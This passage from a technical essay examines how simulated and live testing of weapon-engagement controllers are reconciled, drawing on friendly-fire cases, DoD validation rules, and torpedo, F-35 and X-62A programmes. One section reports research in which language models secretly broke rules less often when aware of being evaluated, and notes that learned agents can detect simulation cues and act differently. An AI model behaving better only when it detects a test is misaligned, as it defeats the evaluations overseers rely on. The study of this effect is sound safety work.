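Since simulated runs are plentiful and live ones are trustworthy, statisticians have looked for ways to use both. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires evaluators to quantify their confidence in simulation results with live data. One recent method comes from robotics. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, pair each live trial with a simulated copy of the same situation and use the differences to correct the simulator's average:

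estimate = average of the simulated runs + average of (live result − simulated result) over the pairs.

Suppose a weapon intercepts its target in 90% of 10,000 simulated engagements. The developers also stage 50 live trials and simulate each one. The weapon succeeds in 41 of the live trials (82%) and in 46 of the simulations of those trials (92%). The simulator overstates the success rate by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 90 − 10 = 80%. This is below the live result of 82% because the 50 situations were slightly easier than average, which the developers could tell only from the simulator.

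If the simulator usually agrees with the live result, the differences are small and the margin of error shrinks. Badithela and colleagues tested the method on robot arms that handle objects and needed 20–25% fewer live trials to reach a given margin. When the gap between simulator and reality was too large, the method didn't reduce the number of trials. The saving is modest, but the method doesn't need an accurate simulator, because a poor one widens the margin without making it wrong.

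The guarantee holds only if developers draw the live trials at random from the situations in which the weapon will operate. Robot researchers can come close to this by shuffling objects on a table. Weapons developers cannot sample future battles at random, and safety rules exclude some of the situations that matter most. If all 50 trials take place in clear weather against a cooperative target drone, the correction is valid only for those conditions, and the share q is as large as before.

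The method also estimates averages, such as the share of targets hit, much better than rare events. Suppose all 50 pairs agree and none contains an unintended engagement. By the shortcut 3/n, the simulator and reality could still disagree in up to 6% of engagements. The 50 pairs therefore cannot support a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000, however many simulated runs are added.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which deals with comparing two versions of a robot's control software, notes that methods for combining live and simulated tests do not cover such comparisons, so these methods cannot yet show whether a software update is an improvement. It also reports that robot-arm evaluations often have only 10 to 60 live trials. A weapon developer might get about as many from a test range.

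## Where simulated and fielded kill chains differ

Fifty paired trials can show how often a simulator disagrees with reality, but developers also need to know where to look. One way is to go through the kill chain stage by stage. At each stage, something in the field can make one of the example controller's five conditions false while the controller's check still passes because it reads an incorrect record.

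| Stage | What a simulator usually assumes | What can happen in the field | Conditions that may be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Each measurement has its own small random error | Interference or a misaligned radar shifts many measurements the same way, or creates objects that don't exist | Identity, Zone, Separation |
| Identification | The classifier has a fixed error rate and friendly transponders reply | A transponder fails, codes are missing or the enemy uses camouflage | Identity, Separation |
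| Tracking | Each object has one track | Tracks swap labels, split or merge | Identity, Zone, Separation |
| Communication | Messages arrive in order after a fixed delay | Links drop or repeat messages, and clocks disagree | Freshness, Separation, Authorisation |
| Authorisation | The operator gives permission on cue and means it | The operator misreads a display, forgets which mode is on or approves out of habit | Authorisation |
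| Weapon effect | The interceptor hits its target or misses harmlessly | The interceptor finds a different object, or debris falls outside the zone | Zone, Separation |
| Assessment | The simulator reports the result correctly | Smoke hides a hit, or wreckage looks like a surviving target | Identity, Freshness (for a second shot) |

The weapon-effect row is easy to overlook because the five conditions apply only at the moment of firing. Suppose the interceptor takes eight seconds to reach its target. The earlier calculation required a measured distance of 1,600 metres to guarantee that a friendly aircraft was really 500 metres from the target when the controller fired. In eight seconds that aircraft can fly another 2,000 metres, and a drone travelling at 200 metres per second covers 1,600. To guarantee 500 metres at the explosion, the rule would have to demand

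1,600 + 2,000 + 1,600 = 5,200 metres.

A rule that strict might stop the weapon from firing whenever friendly aircraft are working nearby. Developers may prefer to check predicted paths instead, but then they need assumptions about how both aircraft will fly.

### Errors that arrive together

Many simulators draw a new random error for every measurement, which makes averaging look very effective. If radar positions are typically off by 50 metres and the errors are independent, the average of 25 of them, corrected for the target's motion, is typically off by only 10 metres. Real errors often share a cause, such as a radar mounted slightly out of line. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the typical error of an average of n measurements is

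50 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) metres.

With ρ = 0.5 and n = 25, that is about 36 metres, and no number of extra measurements would bring it below 35.

Shared errors harm Identity even more. Suppose the controller requires five "hostile" labels in a row, and the classifier mislabels a friendly aircraft in one picture out of ten. If the mistakes are independent, all five labels will be wrong once in 100,000 times. But if the viewing angle causes the mistake, the next four pictures show almost the same angle and will probably get the same label, so the true rate could be close to 1 in 10. SITL with independent errors would produce the lower figure, and reviewers would find no fault in the controller's code.

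### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the British inquiry's findings.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their system displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. They interrogated it using identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but they received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

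The inquiry found that the classification rules were far too broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent towards its airfield fitted the rules. The inquiry thought the rules should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. It had passed a check before take-off, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any interrogation during the mission. The missile battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, though a transponder without power could not have answered that either.

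The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. Its crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. According to the Ministry of Defence, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change.

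The IFF check gave less protection than it appeared to because a missing reply was already one of the criteria for the "missile" label. Another unanswered interrogation added little new evidence, since the label and the failed check both depended on the same dead transponder.

Reviewers who compared the program with its specification would probably have found nothing wrong, because the Tornado met its criteria for a missile. They could have found the cause only by questioning those criteria. SITL could have exposed the problem cheaply if testers had sent simulated friendly aircraft down the published return routes with their transponders off and counted how many the system labelled as missiles. Neither method would have revealed that this battery was missing its radio equipment.

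### The F/A-18

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Military investigators found that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the published summary did not explain the misidentification.

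John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before any shot. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it.

Radar interference then created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found the F/A-18.

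If Hawley is right, code review could have found part of the cause. Reviewers who list every path to "fire" should notice that switching a launcher from standby to ready can release a shot without a further decision. They might still have approved it, since fast automatic fire is the purpose of that mode. SITL could have revealed the danger if a scenario combined a false track with an operator who had forgotten the mode, but a typical simulated operator does not forget it. Engineers would have needed real radars operating near one another, or a model built from measurements of them, to discover the interference itself.

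The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns. It found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had performed very poorly, a problem many training exercises had already shown. It also found that communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were inadequate, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and the Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operating method suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace full of friendly aircraft.

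A simulation's results depend heavily on its mix of friendly and hostile traffic. Two friendly aircraft shot down in 41,000 sorties is about 1 in 20,000. If testers simulated raids with 20 missiles and 20 friendly aircraft, they would need about 1,000 raids on average to see one such error, and they might reasonably call that an excellent result. At the same error rate in Iraq, two of the 11 targets Patriot fired at in these engagements were friendly.

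### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner's flight, and the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the recordings with what the crew reported and remembered.

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports and recollections |
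|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, and at about 12,950 feet when the first missile left | Descending, with several recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, which any aircraft can use | A Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The Mode II signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator had selected the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. His equipment received replies from within a range window that did not move with the selected track, and he left the window near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a reply from the airfield to the ship.

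The false report of a descent is harder to explain. Medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack unconsciously distorts information to fit that expectation. One operator, sure the aircraft was an F-14, called out a falling altitude although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who passed the report to the captain did not check the console in front of him. The investigators also suggested that someone might have confused range with altitude. The airliner did not pass through the remembered altitude of 7,800 feet until 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

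Senior officers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that the ship was fighting small boats, the aircraft had not answered warnings and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

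That opinion supports automation, since a controller that takes altitude directly from the track doesn't rely on anyone's memory of it. But the crew had also entered the aircraft into the system as an F-14. An automatic controller would have received that label as data, and the Identity check could have passed.

Code reviewers could have noticed that the listening window did not follow the selected track, and asked how an operator would know which aircraft had replied. But they could not have predicted that the crew would misread a correct altitude. SITL would have missed the misreading too, because a checker that compared Aegis tracks with the simulated truth would have found close agreement. Testers needed real crews at working consoles, with too much happening at once, to expose the problem. Crist recommended adding measures of human effectiveness to battle simulations, and Crowe wanted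 the ship's large displays to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

### Operators in the simulation

Many simulations model the operator as a delay followed by a correct answer. A general described the operator's job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that people are very poor at supervising a machine that is nearly always right, and that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

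If the simulator assumes that operators stop nine out of ten mistaken engagements and real operators stop one out of ten, the true rate of unintended engagements is nine times the estimate. Developers can measure the share of mistaken engagements that operators stop by mixing false targets into long exercises that consist mostly of routine traffic.

Better equipment since 1988 has not removed the problem. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Nobody suffered major injuries. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some of them systemic.

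### An opponent who adapts

Scenario designers usually write the enemy's moves before a run starts, but a real enemy can watch how the weapon responds and change tactics. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 possible tactics and only one ever causes an unintended engagement, perhaps by flying a drone so close to a friendly aircraft that their tracks swap. That tactic works half the time. Testers who sample the tactics evenly will estimate a rate of 1 in 2,000. An enemy who tries them one at a time in random order will reach the bad one after about 500 attempts on average. Once the enemy recognises its effect and keeps using it, the rate is 1 in 2. With cheap drones, 500 attempts might take only a few weeks.

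Enemies can also exploit the specification. If the controller labels a track hostile only above a certain speed, an attacker who discovers the limit can fly just below it. Crowe similarly argued about the Vincennes that an attacker could use an airliner's transponder mode and would probably prefer a civilian air corridor if that caused confusion. The investigators concluded that commanders could not ignore an approaching aircraft just because it behaved like an airliner. Loosening the rules to catch such an attacker would put real airliners at greater risk.

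Camouflage is a simpler adaptation. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

Testers can have a search program control the enemy in SITL, as adaptive stress testing controlled the pilots in the ACAS X study. The program will find bad combinations of the moves available in the simulator, but it can't test the software against decoys that a real enemy could invent and nobody has modelled.

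### What learned components lose outside the simulator

Learned components often perform worse on real inputs than on simulated ones, and researchers have measured this drop in both perception and control. In *Every Pixel Matters*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2020) trained a car detector on images from a video game and tested it on real street scenes. It scored about 40 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, while the same detector scored about 70 when trained on real street scenes. Adapting the game-trained detector with unlabelled real images raised its score to 49. Newer methods do better, but they also need real images, which may be scarce for an enemy's latest drone.

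In robot control, *ASAP* (Tairan He, Jiawei Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid robot in simulation to copy athletic movements. It then recorded how the real robot's motion differed from the simulator's prediction, used the differences to correct the simulator, and trained the robot again. This reduced the robot's errors in following the movements by up to about half, so inaccurate physics in the simulator had caused much of the error.

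Accuracy can drop just as much when field conditions go from good to bad. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, on Maven, a US military system that combines intelligence and helps people choose targets. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, but less than 30% of the time in adverse conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Current models may well be better, but testers should still report accuracy separately for each kind of weather, because a simulation run mostly in sunshine would produce a misleadingly high average.

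A learned agent may also behave differently in simulation because it can detect signs that a run is simulated. Simulated images may have unusually clean edges, and simulated radar noise may be too regular. If training rewards one behaviour when these cues are present and another when they are absent, the agent can learn to switch between them without being programmed to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers programmed their engine software to recognise emissions tests and behave differently during them.

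Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found a related effect in language models. They tested whether models would secretly break rules, and edited the models' written reasoning to make them more or less aware that they were being evaluated. The models secretly broke rules less often when made more aware of the evaluation, and more often when made less aware. A model that recognises a test can therefore appear better behaved than it is.

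This doesn't apply to the example controller's five written rules, because reviewers can confirm that no line of code responds to such cues. It could apply to the controller's image classifier, or to a language model that helps choose targets. Developers can check for usable cues by training a simple program to distinguish simulated inputs from recorded real ones. If that program is right 99% of the time, the learned component has access to the same cues, though it may not use them.

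### Old information about a target

A controller test also assumes its target data are correct. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed about 120 children. IBTimes UK's *Overreliance on Palantir AI System Contributed to US Strike That Killed 123* (2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation blamed outdated intelligence, rushed targeting and excessive reliance on Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, says that an analyst's note was missed and that systems did not exchange information.

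In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) describes Maven as a decision-support program, so it supported human decisions and did not control engagements.

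The same kind of stale data could pass every test of the example controller. The freshness check uses the time when a sensor last measured the target, not when anyone last confirmed what the target is. A camera might have measured a building's position one second ago while the label "military" was ten years old. Developers could give the label its own date and have the controller withhold fire once the label is too old. This helps only if someone looks at the building again before renewing the date.

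## Checking the simulator against partial live tests

If a simulator leaves out radar interference, running it more times will not reveal the omission, so developers have to compare the simulator with real-world measurements. Before a weapon has been used in combat, these measurements usually cover only parts of an engagement, such as a sensor's errors on one flight or an interceptor's path over a test range.

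### Predict, test, compare, refine

Developers validate a simulator iteratively. They choose the quantities to compare, use the simulator to predict them for a planned live test, run the test, and measure the difference between the predictions and the results. Then they correct the simulator and use it to predict the next test.

A badly chosen comparison can make the loop worthless. The National Research Council describes how Air Force testers checked a program that predicted which parts of a tank a weapon would damage. They took the parts the weapon had damaged and asked whether the program had given those parts a high probability of damage. A program that predicted damage to every part would have scored well, because nobody checked the undamaged ones. Developers of the example controller would make the same mistake if they compared only the engagements in which it fired.

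Averages can also hide errors. McGinnity (2016), in *The Importance of M&S in Operational Testing*, gives an invented example:

| Test | Live result | Simulated result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | −6 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The differences between the simulated and live results average zero, even though the simulator is wrong in every test. McGinnity therefore recommends showing how the differences vary with the test conditions.

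Live results are usually scarce. IDA (2015), the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes testers struggling to compare a few live shots with hundreds of simulated ones. One method that McGinnity lists is Fisher's combined probability test. Suppose developers fire three interceptors, each in different conditions, and simulate each shot 1,000 times. The live interceptors miss by more than expected, and only 10%, 8% and 12% of the matching simulated shots miss by as much. None of the three results is alarming alone. Fisher's test combines them:

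X = −2 × (ln 0.10 + ln 0.08 + ln 0.12) ≈ 13.9.

If the simulator were accurate, X would follow a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom and reach 13.9 only about 3% of the time. The simulator is probably too optimistic, though the test doesn't show why.

A small live test can miss a large error in the simulator. Suppose the simulator predicts that 90% of shots will hit, the true figure is 70%, and the developers fire five shots. At the usual 5% significance level, they would reject the simulator only if two or fewer hit, which has a 16% chance. With 25 shots, the chance of catching the error rises to about 80%. Developers who skip this calculation, called a power analysis, may report "no significant difference" from a test that had little chance of finding one.

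### What Manual 5000.102 requires

The Department of Defense's rules for simulators are in Manual 5000.102, which took effect on 9 December 2024. They apply when simulation results replace live data that an operational or live-fire test requires. They cover software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop simulation, and include unusual programmes such as missile defence. They do not cover simulators that developers use only to find bugs.

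Each military service has an operational test agency, which accredits simulators for operational tests. At the start of accreditation, the agency must state how much uncertainty it will accept for the intended use. Setting this limit early makes it harder to loosen after a disappointing result.

The people who manage the simulator then write a validation plan. In it, they must list the quantities they will compare, the conditions they will vary and any missing factors that could significantly affect the results, and justify the number of live and simulated trials, for example with a power analysis. For major programmes, the agency must accredit the simulator before the runs that count toward the evaluation, unless the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) grants a waiver.

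Accreditation covers a model only for its intended use, and only in the part of the operating envelope where it was validated. McGinnity calls it a common myth that a model accredited for developmental testing is automatically valid for operational testing.

The manual also forbids validating a simulator with data "used to create, fit, or train it". If engineers adjust a radar model until it reproduces last year's flights, its agreement with those flights shows only that they adjusted it well. To validate the model, they need data from flights they didn't use to adjust it.

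Reports must quantify both statistical and systematic uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from random effects and shrinks as samples accumulate, while systematic uncertainty comes from unknown but constant errors that more samples do not reduce.

The hardest rules to apply concern conditions for which no live data exist. Testers should plan their trials to keep such regions small. Where they can't, the manual allows several substitutes:

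- Sensitivity analysis, in which engineers change the inputs and see how much the results move. This identifies which assumptions matter but can't show that they are true.
- Comparison with a more detailed model, which may share the same mistakes.
- Review by experts. The National Research Council warned that a model can agree with experts because both rely on the same unverified assumptions.
- Extrapolation from physical laws, if engineers understand the simulator's limitations and quantify the uncertainty.
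- Structural validation, in which engineers split the model into parts and validate each part and every connection between them.

The manual adds that missing live data "may prevent the accreditation" of a simulator for such a region. It gives no threshold, so the decision depends on the agency's judgment. The 2016 guidance that the manual replaced was more direct. McGinnity quotes it as saying that simulators "should not be accredited until a rigorous comparison of live data" with their predictions is done.

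### A radar checked at two distances and used at a third

Suppose the example weapon must engage drones 8 kilometres away, but the test range has so far allowed flights only at 2 and 4 kilometres. The developers fly a drone that records its own position and take 100 radar measurements of it at each distance. They compare the sideways error with the simulator's prediction. Scatter here means the standard deviation, a measurement's typical distance from the average.

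| Distance | Average error, simulated | Average error, live | Scatter, simulated | Scatter, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 0 m | 10 m | 4 m | 4 m |
| 4 km | 0 m | 20 m | 8 m | 8 m |

The simulator gets the random error right but misses the real radar's systematic error, which places the drone too far to one side. If the measurements are independent, each live average is uncertain by the scatter divided by √100, which is 0.4 metres at 2 kilometres and 0.8 metres at 4 kilometres. With 10,000 measurements, the uncertainty would fall to a tenth of that and the developers would be surer of the systematic error, but the averages would still be about 10 and 20 metres.

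They now have to predict the error at 8 kilometres. With r as the distance in kilometres, both of these formulas fit the live averages:

error = 5r, which gives 40 metres at 8 km;
error = 6.67 + 0.833r², which gives 60 metres at 8 km.

The earlier calculation for the Separation rule allowed 50 metres for error in the target's position. The rule still guarantees its distance if the first formula is right, with 10 metres left for scatter, but not if the second is right. Random error in the two averages makes the straight-line prediction uncertain by about 2.5 metres. Taking a hundred times as many measurements would cut that uncertainty to 0.25 metres, but would not remove the 20-metre gap between the formulas.

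A radar mounted 0.29 degrees out of line would produce exactly the first pattern, so engineers could check for this by measuring the mounting. They could also arrange a flight at 6 kilometres, where the formulas predict 30 and 37 metres, a difference that 100 measurements would easily reveal. That flight would also provide the fresh validation data that the developers need, because the flights at 2 and 4 kilometres cannot validate the simulator once the developers have used them to correct it.

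All of these measurements come from one radar, and another ship's radar may be misaligned by a different angle. Even 10,000 measurements from the first ship are a sample of one for estimating how much alignment varies between radars. To estimate that, the developers need to measure several radars, even if only briefly.

### Live data before field use

Developers can collect four kinds of real measurement before anyone uses the weapon in the field.

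| Source | Gap it closes | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| HITL runs | Timing, memory and heat on the weapon's own processor | The processor's inputs are still simulated |
| Sensors carried on aircraft without firing | Real sensor errors, weather and background clutter | Launch, interceptor flight and damage |
| Range trials with surrogate targets | The whole sequence, from detection to hit | Real enemy equipment and behaviour |
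| Running the controller silently beside operators | Real traffic, false tracks, data links and crews | Attacks, and the consequences of firing |

An HITL run measures the processor's actual decision time, which could supply the delay D assumed in the authorisation proof.

In a captive carry test, an aircraft flies with a weapon but doesn't release it. Testers can point the weapon's seeker at real targets, including crewed aircraft that nobody could safely shoot at. They can also use recordings from these flights to check whether a classifier trained on simulated images works on real ones. The targets are usually friendly and cooperative, though, so the recordings may contain few examples of enemy aircraft or decoys.

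On a test range, the weapon can fire at a surrogate, such as a drone that imitates an enemy missile. The trial is only as representative as the surrogate. DOT&E's *Mk 48 Torpedo Modifications* reports that the US Navy began work in 2020 and 2023 on better surrogates for the devices that submarines use to distract torpedoes, and expected to have them for operational tests from fiscal 2028.

In silent running, the controller receives the same tracks as a ship's crew, but its output is not connected to a launcher. Engineers log every fire output and investigate any that the crew would not have made. In 2003, Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 coalition sorties. To rule out a similar rate per track with 95% confidence, the developers would need 60,000 independent tracks without a mistaken fire output, by the rule of three (3/n). If the ship saw 200 friendly or civilian tracks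 a day, this would take 300 days. It would take longer if many of the tracks came from the same daily ferry, because those tracks would not be independent.

Silent running rarely includes an attack, so the developers need other evidence that the controller can recognise one. These runs also can't show what would have happened after a shot, because nothing is fired and the target flies on. Operators who know that the controller can't fire may give authorisation more casually than they would with live missiles.

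### Validating a simulator in parts

Developers can combine partial trials instead of covering the whole engagement in one. McGinnity describes this approach for a laser that protects helicopters by jamming heat-seeking missiles. Testers can't fire live missiles at crewed aircraft, so they divide the engagement among several facilities. One laboratory studies the missile's flight path, another includes real threat tracking, and a third uses real missile seekers and countermeasures. Machines imitate a missile's exhaust in outdoor tests. Testers use identical starting conditions at each facility and combine the results into one simulated engagement.

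The connections between the parts also need live evidence. Suppose the example weapon's radar model labels each measurement with the time it was taken, but the data-link model replaces that time with the arrival time. Each model could match its own live tests, yet the six-second delay that defeated the faulty Freshness condition would not show up when the two were joined. Engineers could find the mistake by sending one real measurement through the whole chain and checking its time stamp at the end.

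Separate tests can also miss failures that share a cause, which McGinnity lists as a pitfall. For example, fog might blind a missile-warning sensor and weaken the jamming laser at the same time. Two facilities that each test one device in clear air would miss this combined failure.

### The Navy's torpedo simulator

The US Navy tests its Mk 48 torpedo in a simulated ocean at the Environment Centric Weapons Analysis Facility in Newport, Rhode Island. In these hardware-in-the-loop (HITL) tests, a real torpedo's electronics respond to simulated sonar echoes. McGinnity notes that computers cannot fully reproduce ocean conditions, which limits the accuracy of the predictions. But the Navy can still use the simulator to find out which conditions matter most, then test those at sea.

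According to DOT&E's *MK 48 Torpedo Modifications*, the Navy gathered data from 115 exercise firings against real submarines and ships between November 2019 and September 2020. Only 13 took place in a dedicated test. The other 102 were part of fleet training, which was a sensible way to get live data cheaply. The Navy compared how the torpedo behaved in the water and in the simulator. It concentrated on submarine targets and left the surface-ship models for later.

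DOT&E reported that the Navy had made 193 firings at sea by September 2021, compared with 127 planned. The Navy also ran 216 simulated engagements in fiscal 2021. It still made fewer firings than planned in certain conditions. The extra firings could not make up for those gaps, just as more flights at 2 kilometres would not show how a radar behaves at 8.

The shortfall affected the next version of the torpedo. In its report for fiscal 2024, DOT&E said the postponed tests had left less live data for validating the simulator. The Navy would have to collect the missing data before it could fully use the facility. Full use would cut the live tests for the new version to about half the number in the earlier test design, or roughly 64 firings if the baseline is the 127 planned earlier. In its two previous annual reports, DOT&E had already recommended collecting the data.

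Statisticians have improved the method for comparing live and simulated results. In *Development of Wald-Type and Score-Type Statistical Tests to Compare Live Test Data*, Metts and Miller (2023) fitted one statistical model to live torpedo results and another to simulator results, then tested whether the two models differed. This approach uses data from all the conditions at once, which helps when each has only a few firings, but it can't make up for missing data in a condition with no firings.

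### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35 fighter's operational test included missions against modern air defences that US test ranges could not reproduce. The Pentagon planned to have human pilots fly these missions in a simulator, originally by 2017. In 2015 it dropped a simulator proposed by the aircraft's maker, Lockheed Martin, and gave the work to the Navy, according to *F-35 Testing Delays Continue, Even as Aircraft Has Made Its Combat Debut* (2019). Connecting Lockheed's model of the aircraft to the Navy's simulated battlefield then took longer than expected.

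GAO reported that in August 2020 the programme office decided the simulator did not fully represent the F-35 and barred the simulator from further testing until engineers fixed it. According to The Japan Times (2021), the simulated missions, which made up the final 42% of mission testing, were still outstanding a year later.

The programme accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, with 65 deficiencies still open. DOT&E examined the workarounds and judged the planned tests adequate. Pilots then flew 64 trials: 11 defending against aircraft, 22 against cruise missiles and 31 combining attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. These figures come from DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. The last mission was on 21 September, according to AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test agency. The trials therefore took at most three weeks, following a delay of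 about six years.

GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* says the simulator caused much of the delay in approving full-rate production, which was by then more than ten years late. Production continued at lower rates, and US forces had 628 of the aircraft by the end of September 2023. The programme was right to reject an inaccurate simulator in 2020, but because validation came late, hundreds of aircraft were built before the test was complete.

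The 64 trials were designed to show how well the F-35 performs its missions, and would be too few to establish that a failure is rare. Even if a particular kind of error had never occurred in them, the 3/n shortcut would only give an upper bound of about 1 in 21 on its rate, and that assumes the trials were a random sample.

The work continued after 2023 because new aircraft software needs a new aircraft model. Engineers began adding the next model in August 2024. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* says they planned to deliver an initial version in late 2025, before completing the validation that operational testing requires, and to accredit it in early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The corresponding aircraft software had first flown nearly five years earlier, in December 2021. It went through at least 13 versions instead of the planned three, and many of the deficiencies testers reported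 in fiscal 2025 affected functions that had worked in earlier releases. A simulator with an older model would not have contained those new faults.

### AI pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that an AI program can fly while a safety pilot on board is ready to take over. Developers can use it to test a simulation-trained program in real flight, long before any weapon depends on that program.

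The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, using a real aircraft with simulated opponents and weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without giving their size. In one of the two programmes involved, engineers could update the AI with flight data and fly it again within hours.

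In 2023 the AI flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) does not report who won, but it does report more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The flights are good evidence that a learned program can fly close to another aircraft without an accident, but much weaker evidence about any one version of the software, since the changes averaged almost 4,800 lines per flight.

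The X-62A tests still left out important parts of an engagement. The aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (May 2025). In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres in the aircraft, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI* (2026).

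The sensor gap began to close that April, when the AI used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft (Kohler, 2026, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights. The company, which supplied the sensor and has an interest in the result, does not give the number of attempts, so we can't calculate a success rate.

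The April flights used real data to test the sensing, tracking and manoeuvre that an engagement controller needs. The T-38 was a surrogate target flown by the testers' own side, and an intercept meant reaching a position from which a fighter could attack. The AI did not have to decide whether the aircraft was hostile or whether to fire. The next upgrade will add a radar and modern data links, which should let testers compare more of a simulated kill chain with a real one.

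## The dispute over weapons that cannot be tested before use

The X-62A's engineers can fly again when a result puzzles them, but nobody can stage a nuclear attack to test a shield against one. The United States planned such a shield after President Reagan called in March 1983 for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Planners of the resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), imagined software that would control satellites, radars and interceptors and have about half an hour to deal with thousands of warheads. Computer scientists disagreed about whether anyone could trust that software before its first battle, and many of their arguments also apply to smaller weapons.

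### Parnas's six premises

David Parnas had spent more than eight years working on real-time software for military aircraft, and he had no general objection to defence research. On 28 June 1985 he resigned from SDI's computing panel. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the eight short essays that accompanied his resignation, he based his case on six features of the planned system:

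1. Unknown targets. Nobody would know the flight characteristics of the enemy's missiles and decoys until the battle. Programmers need to assume something about them to choose recognition methods and noise filters, and the enemy could make those assumptions wrong on the day.
2. Unpredictable channels and surviving components. The enemy would attack the network as well, so nobody could predict how its links would behave or which parts would still work. Parnas had seen software cope with broken parts only when failures were predictable, rare and independent, when there was spare capacity, and when a late answer did no lasting harm.
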